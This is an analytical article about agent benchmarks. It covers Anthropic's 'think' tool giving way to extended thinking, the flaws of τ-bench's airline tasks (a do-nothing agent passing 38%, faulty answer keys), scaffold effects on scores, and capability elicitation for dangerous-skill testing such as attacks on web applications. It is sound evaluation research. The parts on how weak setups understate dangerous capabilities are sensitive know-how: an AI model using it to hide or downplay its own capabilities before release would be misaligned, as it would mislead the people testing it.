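On 15 December 2025, Anthropic added a note to the top of its March post. It now recommended extended thinking instead of the "think" tool "in most cases", saying that extended thinking had improved since its first release and offered similar benefits with better integration and performance. The note gives no scores to support this advice.

The main change was that later Claude models could reason between tool calls without the "think" tool. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had needed the tool for this because its extended thinking did not resume after tool results. With the first Claude 4 models, developers could turn on reasoning between tool calls through what Anthropic lists as a beta setting from May 2025. On newer models it is automatic.

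According to *Thinking*, part of Anthropic's current documentation, the developer's program must return Claude's earlier reasoning unchanged when it sends back the result of a tool call. Claude can then continue from that reasoning and think about the result before it acts. An agent with the "think" tool would have called that tool at this point.

Claude's reasoning also stays in the context longer than it did in March 2025, when only notes written with the "think" tool remained after the customer's next message. According to Anthropic, Opus models since Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet models since Claude Sonnet 4.6 keep their reasoning from earlier turns by default. The tool has therefore lost its two practical advantages for most current models. Claude Haiku 4.5 is an exception because it can't reason between tool calls and keeps its reasoning only for the current turn.

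Claude now decides for itself whether a step needs reasoning, and no setting guarantees that it will reason at a given step. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* warns that Claude can skip reasoning after a tool result, even on the highest effort setting, and that it tends to reason less as a conversation gets longer. This could matter for tasks like the airline ones, which often depend on what a lookup returns. Developers can ask for more reasoning in the system prompt, and Anthropic advises them to test such instructions on a sample of their own traffic.

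The "think" tool also left a record that developers could read in full. With current models, developers get at most a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model. Some recent models can add short updates between tool calls about what they have just found and what they will do next. Claude writes these for the person watching the agent, but the full text also goes back into its context, much as a "think" note did.

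## What the airline scores measure, and what they imply for capability testing

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited ten agent benchmarks, including τ-bench. They found that an agent that returns only empty replies passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks.

In 19 of the 50 airline tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that never modifies the database always reaches that outcome. Only about 7 of the 115 retail tasks are like this.

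Because the do-nothing agent behaves the same way in every trial, it scores 38% at every k. Anthropic's baseline scored 33.2% even at k=1. The "think" tool with the optimized prompt scored well above 38% at k=1 but fell to 34.0% at k=5. For reliability across five trials, the do-nothing agent would have scored higher than all four of Anthropic's configurations.

An empty reply would fail the other 31 tasks, so these results don't show that Claude was a worse agent than an empty reply. A real agent can easily fail a task that an empty reply passes. Claude had tools that could change the data and a customer asking it to use them, so it had to recognise that the request broke a rule and keep refusing. However, the score doesn't distinguish a refusal based on the right rule from one based on a misreading.

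Anthropic has not published which tasks Claude passed, but the counts worked out earlier set some limits. In the baseline, Claude solved 30 tasks at least once. At most 19 of those required no change, so at least 11 did require one. With the tool and the prompt it solved 44 tasks at least once, of which at least 25 required a change. (This assumes that Anthropic's slightly revised version of the dataset had the same 19 no-change tasks.)

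Given these limits, anywhere from none to all of the 63 extra successes could have come from the no-change tasks. If most did, the prompt mainly helped Claude refuse correctly. That is plausible, since the prompt included an instruction to compare each planned action with the policy. Refusing correctly is a useful skill, but a narrower one than handling airline requests in general. Retail has few tasks of this kind, so it would offer much less room for the same improvement.

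Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers publish a trivial agent's score for comparison, which τ-bench's developers had not done. The problem persists in τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench, where *Veritas* (2026) counts 24 airline tasks whose reference solution changes nothing in the database.

### Faulty tasks and the clean subset

A separate problem is that Princeton's HAL leaderboard lists 24 of the original airline tasks as faulty. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the Princeton paper behind the leaderboard, credits the discovery to *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Amazon researchers.

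Princeton's page for the remaining 26 tasks, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, describes what was wrong with the others. Some answer keys contain wrong passenger details. Some contradict the policy, for example by cancelling a flight that an agent isn't allowed to cancel. Other tasks are ambiguous, or request actions that are impossible because the dates are in the past.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar fault in τ²-bench. A customer asks the agent to cancel two reservations and give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The two that remain cost $402 and $306, so the agent answers $708. It also takes all five expected actions and leaves the database in the correct state, but it fails because the scoring code checks for "1628", a total that includes the reservations the customer wanted to cancel.

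Such errors are easy to miss. Zhu and colleagues passed τ-bench on correct answer keys in their own checklist because the τ-bench paper describes a manual check. Audits of failed runs can also miss problems. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares Amazon's list with a second manual check and with judgements by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For a failed run, the two models read the transcript, the policy and the answer key, then judged whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. They did not review successful runs, so they could not find tasks that agents pass for the wrong reasons.

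Removing the faulty tasks raises the top score on Princeton's leaderboard from 58.8% on all 50 tasks to 83.1% on the clean subset. If both figures come from the same runs, with five trials per task, the agent that scored 83.1% passed 108 of 130 trials on clean tasks. No agent passed more than 147 of the full 250 trials, so this one could have passed at most 39 of the 120 trials on faulty tasks, or about a third.

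Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 58.4% was almost as high as the best score on all 50 tasks, but some of its successes must have been on faulty tasks. With the tool and the prompt, Claude solved 44 tasks at least once. Only 26 of the 50 are clean, so at least 18 of the tasks it solved were faulty. Even if its best results were all on clean tasks, at least 30 of its 146 successes were on faulty ones. The minimum for the baseline is 4 of 83. These minimums assume that Anthropic's version of the dataset still contained the faults.

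A pass on a faulty task can be deserved, because the answer key for an ambiguous request may match a reasonable reading of it. But if the key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids, an agent can pass only by breaking the policy.

The effect on a comparison depends on what each setup does with the faulty tasks. Suppose setup A solves 10 of the 26 clean tasks and setup B solves 15:

| Results on the 24 faulty tasks | A | B | B's lead in points | B's relative gain |
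|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the test | 10 of 26 | 15 of 26 | 19 | 50% |
| Both fail all 24 | 10 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 10 | 50% |
| Both pass all 24 | 34 of 50 | 39 of 50 | 10 | 15% |
| B passes 6, A none | 10 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 22 | 110% |
| A passes 6, B none | 16 of 50 | 15 of 50 | −2 | −6% |

Impossible tasks therefore shrink the lead in percentage points but not the relative gain, while tasks that everyone passes shrink both. The last two rows are more worrying because their faults favour one setup. Anthropic's prompt restates some airline rules in compact form, and a simplified rule might happen to match a wrong answer key. But if the prompt makes Claude follow the policy more strictly, Claude would lose points wherever the key breaks the policy, and the true gain would be larger than reported. Anthropic could settle this by publishing its results task by task.

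### How far the scaffold moves a score

Every agent score also depends on the scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around the model. Princeton ran the airline tasks with two scaffolds. One is a tool-calling agent made for τ-bench. The other is a generalist agent, which Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, built to work on several benchmarks with the same general-purpose tools and prompts. These are four of the models on *TAU-bench Airline*, with one run per score:

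| Model | Tool-calling agent | Generalist agent |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini High | 56% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 44% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44% | 56% |

OpenAI's o4-mini, on its high reasoning setting, scored 38 points lower when Princeton changed the scaffold. Sampling error could explain a difference of about 17 points between two such runs, so most of the drop is real. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 12 points higher with the generalist agent, which is within the margin of error.

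With a score of 18%, o4-mini passed 9 tasks, so it failed at least 10 of the 19 that an empty reply passes. Either it made changes it should not have made, or something in the setup broke. In one such breakdown that Kapoor and colleagues describe, an agent hits a provider's request limit and fails silently, and the benchmark records a wrong answer. Whatever the cause here, a tester who used only the generalist agent would have badly underrated o4-mini.

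The choice of scaffold also determines which model scores higher. With the tool-calling agent, o4-mini leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 12 points, but with the generalist agent it trails by 38. Giving every model the same scaffold doesn't make the comparison fair, because it favours the models that the scaffold suits.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56% is close to the 58.4% that Anthropic got with the "think" tool and the optimized prompt. If the generalist agent had no such tool, the similar scores would suggest that Claude could do about as well without it. But the leaderboard and Kapoor and colleagues' description of the scaffold don't show whether it included one. The 56% also comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence either way.

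Outside customer service, too, a model's score can depend on its scaffold. In CORE-Bench Hard, agents try to reproduce the results of research papers. Princeton's page *Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025)* lists that model at 28.9% with CORE-Agent, a scaffold made for the benchmark, and at 46.7% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Opus 4.1 did better with CORE-Agent, scoring 51.1%, than with Claude Code, where Princeton's *Claude Code* page lists it at 42.2%.

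More reasoning does not improve accuracy any more reliably than a different scaffold does. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the higher setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of them.

### Capability elicitation

Capability elicitation means finding the setup that brings out a model's best performance. It matters most when developers test a model for dangerous skills, such as breaking into websites, before deciding whether to release it. With a poor setup, the model may fail the test, and the developer may conclude that the model lacks a skill that a user with a better prompt would soon find.

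Anthropic's result shows how much a baseline score can understate what a model can do. Adding the "think" tool, which performs no action, and about a page of instructions raised the airline score by 25 points without retraining the model. A tester who ran only the baseline would have had no sign that the model could score that much higher.

Someone misusing a model can often retry until something works, so pass@k measures that risk better than pass^k. By the counts above, Claude at baseline solved 60% of the airline tasks at least once in five trials, slightly more than the 58.4% it solved in a single trial with the tool and the prompt. With both, it solved 88% at least once in five trials. So Claude could already do many of these tasks some of the time, and part of the improvement was in consistency.

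Elicitation can also go too far, because a setup tuned on the test tasks may raise scores on those tasks but not on new ones. The extreme case is leakage, where the setup contains material from the test. This happened with τ-bench, whose official code included a "few-shot" agent with sample conversations in its prompt for the model to imitate. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 running this agent, then discarded all the results when an automated search of the logs found that some samples came from the test itself.

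There is no evidence that Anthropic's worked examples came from the test, but Claude's failures on the test may have shaped them. How much this matters depends on how the score is used. An airline that wants to know how well Claude can serve its customers would write a prompt adapted to its task anyway, and so might a criminal with a particular target. But 58.4% is not a good estimate of how Claude would do under an unfamiliar policy without a prompt adapted to it.

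Bad grading can also exaggerate dangerous skills. In CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack web applications, one check treated a delay command in the database log as proof of a successful attack. Zhu and colleagues point out that the command could appear there without having run. This fault alone inflated scores by 32.5%.

Zhu and colleagues, who include four researchers from the UK AI Safety Institute, turned such cases into a checklist. Besides the score of a trivial agent, it asks benchmark developers to:

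- verify the answer keys, and ideally supply a program that solves every task automatically;
- investigate odd results in pilot runs, such as agents that fail easy tasks or pass only hard ones;
- state whether the benchmark evaluates the model, the scaffold or both;
- report statistical significance and explain how known flaws affect the scores.

The checklist is mostly about whether a benchmark is sound, and less about how hard a tester should work to get a model's best performance. Its references include Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not the March post on the "think" tool.

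Rabanser and colleagues add that testers should run each task several times and vary the wording of the instructions, because many models remain sensitive to harmless rephrasing. They used only one scaffold per benchmark and acknowledge that other scaffolds could give quite different results.

A tester can guard against both errors by dividing the tasks in advance, improving the setup on one part and reporting the score on the other. τ-bench's airline domain is small for such a split. With 25 tasks held back and five trials of each, the standard error would be about 7 points, and Anthropic's 25-point gain would be just large enough to detect. If only half of the 26 clean tasks were held back, the standard error would rise to about 10 points, and the same gain could be luck.
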